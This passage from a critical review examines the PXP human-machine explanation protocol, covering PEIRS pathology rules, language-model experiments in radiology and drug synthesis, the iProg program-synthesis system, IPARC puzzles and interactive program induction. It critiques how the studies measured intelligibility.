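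The pathologist added rule 1 because of sample 5, from a patient who had high TSH and was not receiving treatment. Sample 12 also has high TSH, so the program writes the same comment. But this patient already takes thyroxine, the standard treatment for an underactive thyroid. The pathologist wants the comment to be "thyroxine dose may be too low". The program displays the differences between samples 5 and 12, and the pathologist selects the one that matters. The program then adds:

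- **Rule 2, an exception to rule 1:** If the patient takes thyroxine, write "thyroxine dose may be too low".

The program now handles these samples as follows:

| Sample | TSH | Takes thyroxine | Rules satisfied | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | High | No | 0, 1 | Possible underactive thyroid |
| 12 | High | Yes | 0, 1, 2 | Thyroxine dose may be too low |
| 13 | Normal | Yes | 0 | None |
| 14 | High | Yes | 0, 1, 2 | Thyroxine dose may be too low |

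The correction also applies to sample 14, which the pathologist has never discussed with the program. It doesn't affect sample 5, because that patient doesn't meet the new condition, or sample 13, because the program checks rule 2 only after rule 1 has been satisfied. The abstract of *Ripple down rules* describes this as using knowledge only in the context in which the expert supplied it. An expert therefore doesn't have to foresee how a new rule might interfere with hundreds of others.

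In the notation of the protocol, the exchange about sample 12 would be:

(INIT, (sample 12, possible underactive thyroid, TSH high))

(REFUTE, (sample 12, thyroxine dose may be too low, TSH high and takes thyroxine))

(REVISE, (sample 12, thyroxine dose may be too low, TSH high and takes thyroxine))

(RATIFY, (sample 12, thyroxine dose may be too low, TSH high and takes thyroxine))

Either side then sends TERM. If the pathologist had accepted the first comment, the record would have been INIT, RATIFY, TERM, which is one-way intelligible for the pathologist.

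The formal rule does not always produce these labels. In the example, the pathologist changed both the comment and the reason. Unless AGREE ignores the extra condition, both comparisons fail and the rule gives REJECT. The machine would then not revise its rules, whereas PEIRS learned from such corrections immediately.

### The record of PEIRS and its successors

PEIRS began with about 200 rules. Over about 120 working days, a pathologist with no programming experience corrected the program, bringing the total to about 950, or roughly six new rules a day. Baskar and colleagues report that the program then gave the right comment for the right reason about 92 per cent of the time. Since the rules came from a pathologist, "right" presumably means that an expert agreed. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and about 100 of them received comments.

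The program stayed in routine use for about four years and grew to about 2,000 rules, according to Srinivasan and colleagues. The hospital stopped using it after installing a new information system that could not send it cases.

The method was in commercial use for longer. By 2000, Glenn Edwards, the pathologist who was lead author of the 1993 paper on PEIRS, was chief executive of Pacific Knowledge Systems in Sydney. Skjei interviewed him for *Promise versus practice of expert systems* (2000) about why so few expert systems had become commercial products. The company's product did find customers. One laboratory added more than 16,000 rules in 29 months while its system interpreted six million cases (*Experience with Ripple-Down Rules*, 2005), or about one new rule for every 375 cases.

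Beamtree Holdings later acquired the company. By 2013, one of its systems had about 3,000 rules and had interpreted biochemistry reports for about seven million patients over nine years. It remained in use until October 2022, when it was handling about 8,000 reports a day. Some of these figures come from data that Beamtree and Paul Compton, a developer of the method, supplied to Baskar and colleagues.

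This record is impressive, but the volumes are not counts of intelligible sessions. Each correction that produced a rule fits the REFUTE and REVISE pattern. An uncorrected report could be a RATIFY, or one that no expert read closely. The method also depends on someone noticing the mistake. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes that a program should recognise when a case is beyond its competence and ask for help. In PXP, this request would be an INIT with a question mark in place of the prediction.

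PEIRS could do less than the two-way label suggests. It could not construct rules by itself, and Srinivasan and colleagues concede that it therefore could never suggest anything new to a pathologist who was unsure. It also had to accept every correction, even a mistaken one. Its vocabulary was largely fixed at the start. If two samples needed different comments but looked identical in that vocabulary, the pathologist could not write a rule to separate them.

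### Fitting labels after the fact

The vocabulary describes all four records reasonably well and makes some useful differences between them easy to see. The Covid system never responded to the radiologist, the neural networks never gave a chemist an explanation, and in the other two systems a human objection could lead to a new rule. But fitting these records is an easy test, because almost any exchange of opinions and reasons contains agreement, objections and changes of mind. Where the records did not fit, Baskar and colleagues supplied what was missing, such as the look-up table in the drug-design case and the automatic updates in ACUITY. A stricter test would be to have several people who had not designed the protocol label the same records, and then compare their labels.

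The four cases are also not an independent sample. Srinivasan was a co-author of the papers on Covid, drug design and PEIRS, and wrote ACUITY's underlying software. He knew these systems well, which probably made the descriptions more accurate. It also means nobody searched for systems that the labels might describe badly.

None of these results can show that the protocol helped, because nobody was using it. PEIRS may have succeeded because its subject was narrow, because the pathologist corrected it every working day, or because exceptions are easy to add. The last explanation has some direct evidence, since researchers who rebuilt an older diagnostic program with ripple-down rules went from adding about two rules a day to ten an hour. This supports ripple-down rules as a way of storing corrections, but it doesn't show that labelling the corrections helps. The drug-design study also included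 a proper comparison, but it varied the chemical knowledge rather than the use of the protocol.

To measure the protocol's effect, researchers would have to give similar experts the same machine, with and without the protocol, and compare how often they reached the right answer. They would first need a system that runs the protocol, such as the one Mestha and colleagues built for their trials in radiology and chemistry. They would also need cases in which the machine is right and the person is wrong. In the four relabelled records, no person sends a REVISE, and the only REFUTEs from a machine represent neural networks whose predictions failed to improve.

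## Experiments with language models in radiology and drug synthesis

Mestha and colleagues built the first system that chooses the labels during a session, rather than assigning them to old records afterwards. A language model proposes answers and the human side tests them. In the radiology experiment, the model diagnosed X-rays, and a database compiled with expert knowledge stood in for the human. In the drug experiment, the model planned how to synthesise molecules, and human chemists responded. The team presented the work at a 2025 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

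The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. Much stronger models exist now, so the results are a poor guide to how well a current model would read an X-ray or plan a synthesis. They are better evidence of how the protocol behaves when one agent is a general-purpose language model.

### How a session runs

The two sides never contact each other directly. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the implementation is a simple "blackboard" system, in which both sides write to a shared table of messages and a scheduler decides whose turn it is:

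1. The scheduler calls the language model, which writes a label, a prediction and an explanation to the table.
2. The scheduler reads this message and passes it to the human side.
3. The human side compares the message with its own prediction and explanation, and writes a labelled reply.
4. The scheduler gives the reply to the model as part of its next prompt. The turns alternate until the session meets a stopping condition or reaches 10 messages.

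If the model opens the session, the human side can send at most five replies, and the model can respond to them at most four times. The limit covers messages of every kind, so it ends some sessions that PXP(k) would not, such as one that alternates between REFUTE and REVISE. It also limits the resources a session can use, which Baskar and colleagues had left to implementations.

In the formal model, an agent that runs LEARN may acquire a new model. Claude's internal parameters stayed fixed in these experiments, so a correction could affect it only as text in a prompt. Claude could therefore use an objection to revise its answer without learning anything it would apply to the next X-ray.

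A second call to a language model judged whether two explanations agreed. This gives AGREE a practical definition for ordinary prose, which the formal model lacked. However, the language model may give a different answer if it compares the same two explanations again, or in the opposite order. The two sides would then no longer be compatible, and the proofs about how sessions end would not apply. Yuan and colleagues call the choice of label deterministic, but this is true only of the rule that turns two comparisons into a label, not of the language model's comparisons.

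### Twenty X-rays and twenty molecules

The two experiments were about the same size but had very different human sides:

| | Radiology | Drug synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 X-rays | 20 molecules |
| Model's prediction | A diagnosis | A plan for making the molecule |
| Human side | A database | Chemists |
| Could the human side change its answer? | No | Yes |

Mestha and colleagues ran the radiology experiment five times. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so repeated runs help show how much of a result is due to chance. The five runs made 100 sessions but used the same 20 X-rays. If those X-rays happened to be easy, the results of all five runs would be too optimistic.

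A database is a convenient substitute for a radiologist because it isn't subject to fatigue and always gives the same answer. It resembles the oracle in this respect, but it also gives reasons, and its answers aren't guaranteed to be right. Because the model's arguments can't change the database's answers, if the database had the wrong diagnosis for an X-ray and the model had the right one, the two could agree only if the model switched to the wrong diagnosis.

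### A looser meaning for REVISE

Mestha and colleagues changed the rule for REVISE. In the formal model, an agent sends REVISE only if its new prediction and explanation both fit the other side's. In the experiments, an agent sends it after changing its own last answer, whether or not the two sides now agree.

An invented exchange about aspirin shows the difference. Chemists make aspirin by using acetic anhydride to attach an acetyl group (a small cluster of atoms) to salicylic acid. The model and a chemist agree on this plan from the start, so their predictions match throughout. Their explanations agree if both name the same point of attachment and the same catalyst (a substance that speeds up the reaction).

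| Message | Sender | Explanation | Label in the experiments | Label under the formal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | Attaches at the carboxyl group | INIT | INIT |
| 2 | Chemist | Attaches at the hydroxyl group, with sulphuric acid as catalyst | REFUTE | REFUTE |
| 3 | Model | Attaches at the hydroxyl group | REVISE | REFUTE |
| 4 | Chemist | Attaches at the hydroxyl group, with sulphuric acid as catalyst | REFUTE | REFUTE |
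| 5 | Model | Attaches at the hydroxyl group, with sulphuric acid as catalyst | REVISE | REVISE |
| 6 | Chemist | Attaches at the hydroxyl group, with sulphuric acid as catalyst | RATIFY | RATIFY |

Only message 3 has a different label. The model has corrected the point of attachment but still hasn't mentioned the catalyst, so its answer has changed without reaching agreement. That one label is enough to change some of the verdicts:

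| Verdict | Rule in the experiments | Formal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible for the model, if the session stops after message 4 | Yes | No |
| Two-way intelligible, if the session stops after message 4 | No | No |
| Two-way intelligible after message 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Grade for the model after message 6 | Ultra-strong | Neither strong nor ultra-strong |

The two rules can also give different results for two-way intelligibility if the chemist gives way. Suppose that after message 3 the chemist decides the catalyst isn't worth mentioning, adopts the model's explanation and sends REVISE, and the session ends there. The rule in the experiments counts both sides as having revised, so the session is two-way intelligible. Under the formal rule, the session is intelligible only for the chemist, because the model has sent only INIT and REFUTE.

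Labels assigned under the looser rule used in the experiments show more clearly whether the model reacts to criticism. Message 3 is a real response to the chemist's objection, but the formal rule gives it the same label as a flat refusal to change. The looser rule also allows the long sequences of REFUTE and REVISE in some of Baskar and colleagues' examples, which the formal rule excludes for compatible agents.

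However, an agent can revise its explanation without improving it or bringing it closer to the other agent's. If the model had replied to message 2 by moving the acetyl group to a third position that the chemist never suggested, it would still have sent REVISE. Yuan and colleagues interpret a REVISE as a sign that one agent found the other's explanation persuasive, which would be wrong in this case. Two agents could keep changing their explanations without ever agreeing, and their session would still count as two-way intelligible.

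Baskar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of the lucky machine that happens to give the right prediction but explains it with gibberish. Each time the human refutes the explanation, the machine revises it into different gibberish. Baskar and colleagues class this session as one-way intelligible for the machine, a classification that depends on the looser meaning of REVISE.

### What the 85 to 95 per cent measures

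Between 85 and 95 per cent of the sessions were two-way intelligible, and Mestha and colleagues treat the results as early evidence that the protocol can capture intelligibility between people and language models. But on the human side, the database could not send a REVISE and the chemists never did. A session therefore became intelligible for the human side only when that side ratified the model's answer, so the figure can be no higher than the share of sessions in which the human side accepted the model's prediction and explanation.

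The looser REVISE rule probably did little to raise this figure. If the human side gives the same answer throughout, it can ratify only once the model's answer fits its own. Between compatible agents, the model's last change would then count as a REVISE under either rule. The looser rule affects verdicts about the model alone more, as in the aspirin example, where it turned a session with no grade into an ultra-strong one.

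A more important limitation of the radiology experiment is that the human side's first objection could reveal the answer. Every message contains the sender's prediction and explanation, so a REFUTE from the database gives the model the diagnosis and explanation that the database will accept. A model that copied them would receive a RATIFY on the next turn.

An invented set of results for 20 X-rays shows how well such a model could do. It copies the database's answer whenever it gets a REFUTE, and it returns a RATIFY whenever it gets one:

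| Model's first answer | X-rays | Labels in order | Two-way intelligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation both fit the database's | 8 | INIT, RATIFY, RATIFY | Yes |
| Only one of them fits | 9 | INIT, REFUTE, REVISE, RATIFY | Yes |
| Neither fits | 3 | INIT, REJECT | No |

This model's first answer is fully acceptable for only eight of the 20 X-rays, but 17 of its sessions, or 85 per cent, are two-way intelligible. Only sessions that start with a completely wrong answer fail to qualify, because a REJECT disqualifies a session whatever happens next. Claude may have done much better, but that can't be determined from the two-way figure alone. The share of first answers that the database accepted would be a better measure of the model's ability.

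The experiments are also small. If 17 out of 20 independent sessions (85 per cent) are two-way intelligible, the rate across many similar sessions could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 95 per cent. If 19 are (95 per cent), the range is about 76 to 99 per cent. A difference of two sessions in 20 is too small to show that the protocol works better in one setting than another.

### Why the human side never reached the top grade

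Most of the sessions that were strongly intelligible for the human side were immediate agreements. This follows almost directly from the definition, which rules out any REFUTE or REJECT from that side, so a side that never revises must ratify from its first reply.

No session was ultra-strongly intelligible for the human side, because that grade requires at least one REVISE. Where a database took the human side, this outcome was certain before the experiment began, so it is not evidence of whether the model's explanations would have persuaded a radiologist.

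The chemists' result is more interesting because they could have changed their minds, but it has several possible explanations. They may have been right whenever they disagreed with the model. The model's explanations may have been too weak to persuade them even when its plan was sound. The design may also have discouraged revision, since the model proposed answers and the chemists tested them. People asked to find faults in a plan may not think to question their own view.

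The experiments contain no example of a machine changing a person's mind, although two-way exchange is supposed to allow this as well as the reverse. If chemists never revised even when the model's plan was known to be better, the cause would be the model's explanations or how the chemists saw their role.

### How the model could "understand" without improving

For the chemists' runs, Mestha and colleagues removed a validation check that tests whether a change improves the model's performance. The model could then change its plan and send REVISE in response to an objection, even if the new plan was no better.

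Suppose a chemist objects that a plan uses a dangerous solvent, and the model replaces it with one that is just as dangerous. The model sends REVISE because it has changed its answer. As long as it never sends REJECT, the session is one-way intelligible for the model, which means that the chemist's explanation was intelligible to the model under the protocol's definition, even though the plan is no safer.

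This breaks the connection between the labels and the axioms, which depends on treating a REVISE as improved performance. In the chemists' runs, a REVISE required neither full agreement nor better performance. It showed only that the model made a change after the objection, which is much weaker evidence that it understood the objection than better performance would be.

Restoring the check would help only if it measured what the model has learned. The final plan for a molecule is a poor measure of this, because the chemist has already helped to write it. A better test would compare the model's first plans for new molecules before and after a series of corrections. Suppose a chemist accepts the model's first plans for eight of 20 molecules and corrects the other 12. If the model, with those corrections in its prompt, then produces acceptable first plans for 14 of 20 new molecules, it has probably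 learned something general from them. If it still produces only eight, it has only repaired the plans that the chemist corrected.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found a similar gap between accepting corrections and performing better. It tested concept bottleneck models, which first estimate features that people can name and then use those estimates to choose an answer. The Covid X-ray system had much the same structure. When people corrected the features, the features became significantly more accurate, but the final answers improved very little. The paper suggests that people and the models relied on different features. The models still made the answers easier to interpret and increased people's trust in them.

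That study didn't use PXP or language models, so it can't explain what happened in the chemists' runs. But it shows that a machine can take in a correction accurately and still not give better answers. It also suggests that the people correcting it may not notice, since they may come to trust the machine more anyway.

### The missing comparison with ordinary prompting

Mestha and colleagues did not compare the protocol with ordinary prompting, in which a chemist types objections into a chat window. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would often change its answer in response to those objections too. The experiments therefore can't show whether the labels, the required explanations or the fixed turns affected the plans.

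A comparison could add the parts of the protocol one at a time. Similar chemists would work on the same molecules with the same model, and each group would respond to an unacceptable plan in a different way:

| Chemist's response | What a better plan than in the row above would suggest |
|---|---|
| "Try again" | (starting point) |
| An objection in the chemist's own words | The content of the objection helps |
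| The chemist's own plan and explanation, without a label | Giving a full alternative helps |
| A complete PXP message | The label helps |

Other chemists would then judge the plans without knowing which group had produced each one. The last row matters most for PXP. A label is calculated from the two plans and explanations, which the model can already read in the message, so it may tell the model very little. The labels may mainly help people who read the record later find the disagreements quickly, which would be useful even if the labels didn't improve the plans.

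The comparison should also count the chemists' time. Writing a full plan and explanation takes longer than typing "that solvent is dangerous", and a small improvement might not justify the effort.

### Later applications and the protocol surveys

Since October 2025, PXP seems to have found new applications only in programming, with no further trials in medicine or chemistry. When Yuan and colleagues described PXP in April 2026, the only work they cited for it was the implementation by Mestha and colleagues.

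PXP appears in some surveys of agent protocols, which mostly cover standards for connecting AI agents to tools and to each other. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a domain-specific protocol for interaction between humans and agents. The survey lists PXP's stage of development as "Concept", and lists other protocols as being drafted, coming into use or already a de facto standard. "Domain-specific" describes the two experiments better than the formal model, which does not specify the form of predictions and explanations.

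*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) places PXP among protocols for interaction between users and agents. It says that PXP was not designed for agents driven by language models, but that its design might inspire such systems. This fairly describes the formal model, but the implementation uses a language model on the machine's side. The survey also states that the experiments verified PXP's effectiveness, which is an overstatement because nobody compared PXP with an alternative.

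Yuan and colleagues sort the features of 18 protocols into three layers: delivering messages, giving them a standard format, and making sure that both sides mean the same thing. They find that most protocols do well on the first two but offer little for the third, which they see as the entire purpose of PXP. By their own standard, though, PXP lacks an important label, one for asking a clarifying question. Their example of good communication is a travel agent who is asked for a flight to Springfield and asks which Springfield the customer means. A PXP agent would have to pick a Springfield, explain its choice and wait for a REFUTE.

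## Building programs with a modified protocol

iProg is a system in which a software engineer and a language model write a program together, using the protocol's labels at two stages. The model first proposes a plan that divides the task into parts, and the engineer ratifies or refutes it. They then go through the same exchange for the code of each part. Surana and Srinivasan (2025), in *Engineering Scientific Assistants using Interactive Structured Induction of Programs*, described the first version, iStrucInd, for which the engineer had to draw the plan. In later versions the model proposes it, and in March 2026 the developers renamed the system iProg. Surana's Dhaani application runs the same two stages. It writes only Python, and users need an access key for a language model or a model on their own computer.

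The approach updates the "structured induction" that Shapiro described in 1987, in which a person divided a classification task into concepts and a machine learned a decision tree for each. *ANPL* (2023) describes another system that divides the work this way. Its users outline the program in precise code, and a language model fills in the gaps using descriptions in ordinary language.

### From a description to ratified code

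The plan is a data-flow diagram, in which boxes stand for steps and arrows for the data that passes between them. It contains no loops, so a later step can't send data back to an earlier one. Each step has a description, a pre-condition (what must be true before it runs) and a post-condition (what must be true afterwards).

One of the test tasks was to recognise antimicrobial peptides, which are short proteins that kill microbes. The diagram has eight steps, and the third turns protein sequences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, for a classifier to use. Its specification is roughly this:

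| Part of the specification | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | Use word2vec with skip-gram training, for k-mer lengths of 3 and 5, context windows of 5, 10 and 25, and vector sizes of 100, 200 and 300 |
| Pre-condition | The sequence files are in the right directory |
| Post-condition | The embedding models exist, and later steps can load them |

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A k-mer is a run of k neighbouring letters, so the string MKVLA contains the 3-mers MKV, KVL and VLA. Word2vec, a method from language processing, treats each k-mer as a word and gives similar numbers to words with similar neighbours. There are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations of settings.

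The engineer sends this specification with question marks in place of the program and explanation. The model replies with Python code, which includes a function that cuts sequences into k-mers, and an explanation of the steps. Suppose that this first version saves all 18 models under the same filename, so that only the last one survives. The session might then go as follows:

| Sender | Label | Program | Explanation |
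|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | INIT | ? | ? |
| Model | REFUTE | Version 1 | What each step does |
| Engineer | REFUTE | Version 1 | Each model overwrites the last, so put the settings in the filename |
| Model | REVISE | Version 2 | What each step now does |
| Engineer | RATIFY | Version 2 | Accepted |

The model's first label is REFUTE because the engineer's opening message contains question marks.

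The corrections that Surana and Srinivasan report are just as short. In a task about galaxies, a program crashed because it gave a file the wrong extension, and the engineer sent back the error message. In another step of the peptide task, the program had to replace chemically similar amino acids with a single letter, but it grouped them wrongly. The engineer explained that every letter in the group LIVFMWAY should become A. In both cases the engineer judged the program wrong but its explanation right.

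### What remains of "two-way"

In the original protocol, both sides choose from the same four labels. Here each side has only three:

| What the receiver finds | Engineer sends | Model sends |
|---|---|---|
| Program matches and explanation agrees | RATIFY | RATIFY |
| Only one of the two comparisons succeeds | REFUTE | REFUTE or REVISE |
| Neither comparison succeeds | REFUTE or REJECT | REFUTE |

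The engineer has no program of their own to revise and never sends REVISE. Their replies contain the model's program and an objection to it. MATCH therefore becomes the engineer's judgement of a single answer instead of a comparison of two independent answers. The model never sends REJECT, and sends REVISE whenever it changes its program or explanation. The engineer can send REJECT only after a set number of messages. In the experiments, this number was six, and each session was limited to 10 messages.

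The exchange is still two-way in that the engineer's objections reach the model and can change the code, whereas the radiologist who assessed the Covid system had no such influence. But the model has no effective way to object to the engineer's view. The procedure collects the model's label along with its program but never uses the label, so only the engineer's label determines whether the session continues. If the model sent REFUTE to defend a correct program, the procedure would treat it as a REVISE.

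Surana and Srinivasan keep the original definition of two-way intelligibility. The session ends as soon as the engineer ratifies a program, so the model can't ratify in return, and the session is intelligible for the model only if the model sends REVISE. Oddly, this means that a session is intelligible for the engineer alone if the engineer accepts the first version of the code, but two-way intelligible if that version has a bug and the model fixes it. No session can be ultra-strongly intelligible for the engineer, because that grade requires the engineer to revise.

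### A rejected program can end up in the finished system

The printed procedure for each step of the diagram contains a mistake. It works like this:

1. The model supplies a program and an explanation.
2. The engineer chooses a label.
3. If the label is RATIFY or REJECT, the procedure stops and returns the program.
4. If the label is REFUTE, the procedure adds the engineer's objection to the model's prompt and returns to the first step.

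According to the paper's text, a REJECT returns an empty program, but the printed procedure returns the program that the engineer has just rejected. The main procedure retries a step only if the result is empty, so it treats this step as finished and combines the rejected code with the rest. The 2026 revision has the same fault. Keeping the program only after a RATIFY would fix it.

The software may well follow the prose, and an engineer would probably notice rejected code in the finished system. But another team that implemented the procedure as printed would copy the mistake.

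### Galaxies and peptides

Surana and Srinivasan tested the system on two tasks that teams at Thoughtworks, a software company, had already completed by hand. One was to predict three properties of galaxies from their brightness in 21 bands of the spectrum, using data on 76,455 galaxies. The other was the peptide task, with 14,821 sequences. One experienced engineer worked with GPT-4 on both tasks.

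For comparison, the same engineer gave free-form feedback to a coding assistant (a "copilot") and to GPT-4, with no diagram or labels. The number of exchanges for writing code was the same, 13 for galaxies and 22 for peptides. Both tools also tried each task without feedback, and neither produced a program that ran.

| Measure | iProg | By hand | Copilot with feedback | GPT-4 with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
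| Error, star formation rate | 0.030 | 0.164 | 0.332 | 0.357 |
| Error, dust luminosity | 0.022 | 0.114 | 0.133 | 0.195 |
| Error, stellar mass | 0.020 | 0.058 | 0.140 | 0.149 |
| Error, peptides | 0.024 | 0.021 | Failed | Failed |
| Logic score out of 10, galaxies | 6.69 | 4.57 | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| Logic score out of 10, peptides | 6.32 | 3.54 | – | – |
| Type errors, galaxies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Type errors, peptides | 0 | 48 | – | – |
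| Lines of code, galaxies | 259 | 564 | 48 | 50 |
| Lines of code, peptides | 754 | 3,902 | – | – |
| Engineers and days, galaxies | 1 for 4 | 2 for 30 | 1 for 4 | 1 for 4 |
| Engineers and days, peptides | 1 for 10 | 3 for 60 | 1 for 5 | 1 for 4 |

An automatic code checker produced the logic scores. For peptides, the error is the share of sequences that the program misclassified. For galaxies, it is the standard deviation of the differences between predicted and reference values, so a program whose predictions were all too high by the same amount would have an error of zero.

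The comparison with the hand-built systems is weaker. The engineer who used iProg had helped build those systems, and so already knew the problems and what had worked. Surana and Srinivasan acknowledge this "memory-effect" and call the 2025 results a pilot. A fair trial would need several engineers using the two methods in random order. The original teams also published their work in 2020, so GPT-4's training data may have included it.

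The comparison of iProg with GPT-4 and free-form feedback comes closer to the test that the X-ray and drug-synthesis experiments lacked, because the model, the engineer and the number of coding exchanges were the same. iProg did much better, but it had a diagram and written conditions as well as labels. The diagram alone could explain the difference, since it let GPT-4 write one small piece at a time. The engineer would also have to try the diagram with unlabelled feedback to find out whether the labels helped. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its failures without feedback are weak evidence of what current models can do alone.

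For the 2026 revision, Surana and Srinivasan tested whether a language model could propose the diagram. The engineer ratified a galaxy diagram after three exchanges and a peptide diagram after four. Both had as many steps as the hand-drawn versions. The peptide diagram also saved more intermediate results, which the developers recognised as an improvement on their own design. Surana and Srinivasan report 12 matching arrows between the two peptide diagrams, but the hand-drawn one has only 10, so the arrows can't have been matched one to one.

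The 2026 revision has the same figures for errors, code quality and days as the 2025 version, in which the engineer drew the diagrams. GPT-4's output was partly random in these experiments, so a second run would almost certainly have produced different code. The 2026 figures therefore probably come from the 2025 runs, and don't show how good the code is when the model also proposes the plan.

### The IPARC puzzles

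Data analysis tends to follow familiar steps, so it is easy to plan. Surana, Srinivasan and Bain (2025), in *Structured Program Synthesis using LLMs*, chose a harder test, a set of 600 artificial puzzles called IPARC. Each puzzle has a few pairs of images, and the aim is to find the operations that turn the first image of every pair into the second. Dilation, for example, expands coloured regions, and erosion shrinks them. Each operation uses a small shape called a structuring element. People can rarely work out the answer by looking, and Surana and colleagues knew of no earlier solutions.

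| Category | Puzzles solved | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| A, simple | 100 | 0.2 seconds |
| A, hard | 0 | Over a week |
| B, sequence | 100 | 1.5 seconds |
| B, selection | 100 | 45 seconds |
| B, iteration | 100 | 0.2 seconds |
| B, hard | 100 | A third of a day |

It isn't entirely clear how many puzzles they attempted. They say they chose a "representative set" from each category and measured success as a percentage, so "100" could mean 100 per cent of a smaller number. But in a later attempt at the hard A puzzles they solved 99 and had one left, which implies that they tried all 100 in that category. If they did the same elsewhere, they solved 500 of the 600 puzzles as originally set.

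For each category, the language model and the engineer wrote a general program that searched for a sequence of operations to reproduce the images, rather than solving these puzzles one at a time. The model received worked solutions to two puzzles in the simpler categories and four in the hard ones. A single prompt with the same starting information failed even on the simple puzzles. To check that the model wasn't relying on answers from the internet, Surana and colleagues generated 20 new puzzles of each type and solved them all.

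The hard A puzzles defeated the search because there were too many combinations to try. Reading the code gave the engineer two ideas. The program could discard sequences that could not lead to a solution, and it could pick candidates at random instead of in a fixed order. The results improved as follows:

| Change to the hard A puzzles | Puzzles solved | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Discard hopeless sequences | 29 | 21 hours |
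| Discard hopeless sequences and choose candidates at random | 99 | 3.5 hours |
| Supply an image from partway through the solution | 100 | 7 seconds |

The engineer's changes cut the main search from about 69 billion combinations to about 12 million. This is perhaps the clearest case in the work on PXP of a machine's output changing a person's approach, although the model hadn't suggested either idea. The engineer noticed what the model's code did badly and edited it by hand, and the labels for programs can't record that change of mind.

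Surana and colleagues found that the model could introduce bugs into correct code while working on something else, especially in long sessions. They recommend "freezing" each part once the engineer has verified it, so that the model can reuse it but not rewrite it. Freezing makes a ratification last, which the original protocol doesn't do. PEIRS had a similar safeguard, because its new rules applied only as exceptions to old ones.

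The model also needed a structure before it wrote any code. When prompted for a step-by-step plan and then a program, it produced nothing usable, even for the simplest puzzles. A data-flow diagram worked much better, partly because the engineer could follow it and see which part was wrong. The model's first diagram was never good enough, and took two to five rounds to correct.

One of the published dialogues shows how a REFUTE can discard a good idea. The model had proposed that the erosions in a solution reuse the last two structuring elements from the dilations. The engineer objected that they had never mentioned such a rule and supplied two worked solutions, and Surana and colleagues class the proposal as a hallucination. But in both solutions, the erosions reuse the last *three* elements in the same order:

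| Solution | Elements in the dilations | Elements in the erosions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8, 7, 5, 7 | 7, 5, 7 |
| Second | 7, 5, 7, 2 | 5, 7, 2 |

The model had the number wrong but was close to the correct rule. Its next message, labelled REVISE, dropped the connection between dilations and erosions, which made the search much wider. It found that the elements match in type and order only after another REFUTE and more examples. The first revision was therefore a step backwards, but it counts towards intelligibility like any other REVISE.

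### What running a program can settle

An engineer can often find out within minutes that a program is wrong by running it, whereas a radiologist may need a biopsy to check a diagnosis. The crash in the galaxy task left no doubt that the program was wrong, and the error message explained the problem better than most people would have. Engineers can also test programs on data with known answers, as Surana and Srinivasan did to measure the errors in both tasks.

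The program that grouped the amino acids incorrectly ran without crashing. It could also meet its post-condition, which required only output files with suitable names. The engineer knew what the groups should be and so caught the mistake. An automatic test, such as checking that LIV becomes AAA, would catch it again in any later version. The protocol doesn't require such tests, or even require the engineer to run the program before ratifying it.

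Tests on a few examples also can't prove that a program is correct, because many programs can produce the same outputs for those examples and differ on others. In IPARC, the search stops when it finds operations that reproduce the given images, but these may not be the ones the puzzle's designers used.

### Letting the machine choose the questions

Chan and Cotterell (2026) directly address this ambiguity in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*. Their method is for people who know what a program should do but can't write it. A language model generates many candidate programs, and the system asks the user for the correct output on inputs where the candidates differ. It then discards every candidate whose output doesn't match the user's answer.

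Suppose a user wants to shorten names and gives the example "Ada Lovelace → A. Lovelace". Four equally likely candidate programs fit. All four would turn "Alan Turing" into "A. Turing", so asking about that name would not narrow them down. For "Mary Ann Evans", two would return "M. Evans" and two "M. A. Evans", so the user's answer would eliminate half of the candidates and provide one bit of information.

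In general, the system chooses the input x with the highest expected information gain:

gain(x) = H(D) − Σ p(y | x, D) × H(D, x, y)

D is the set of examples so far, and H(D) is the system's uncertainty, in bits, about which candidate is right. The sum covers every possible output y and weights the uncertainty that would remain after each output by its probability. The system groups candidates that behave identically on a sample of test inputs and counts each group as one candidate. It stops when one group has more than half of the total probability.

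Chan and Cotterell also prove a limit on the number of questions. Let p be the probability that the system initially gives to the correct group, which must be no more than one half, and let γ be the least information that any answer is guaranteed to supply. The number of questions is then at most:

⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

The half-brackets mean rounding down. If p is 1/64 and every answer supplies at least one bit, the system needs at most six questions. If each answer supplies only half a bit, it may need 11. In PXP(k), by contrast, the designer sets the limit in advance, regardless of how hard the case is.

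The limit guarantees that the questions stop, but not that the final program is correct. If the language model initially favours a wrong program that fits every answer, the system will return it. In tests on 1,114 Python functions, 34 to 63 per cent of runs settled on a wrong program. Compared with letting the model choose its own questions, the method still improved accuracy by 3 to 22 percentage points for five of the six small language models tested, but reduced it for the sixth. The highest accuracy was 41.5 per cent. The hidden function answered the questions, so the tests don't show how well the method works when people answer them. People make mistakes, and a single wrong answer would eliminate the correct program.

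In iProg the engineer has to find the fault, while Chan and Cotterell's system looks for the question most likely to expose it. Users of that system don't have to read any code, but the two sides exchange no explanations, so a user can't say why an output is wrong. The two methods could be combined. For example, before the engineer ratified the amino-acid program, the system could generate alternatives and ask what the program should output for LIV. This would suit small functions whose correct output a person can state. It would help less with a step such as training a model to have the lowest possible error, which has no single correct output.

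## Whether agreement shows that an output is correct

Baskar and colleagues claim only that a session ending in agreement is intelligible. Radiologists and chemists may also take the agreement as evidence that the output is correct, because they often can't test an answer as quickly as an engineer can run a program. A hospital that adopted the protocol would probably expect more than intelligibility from it.

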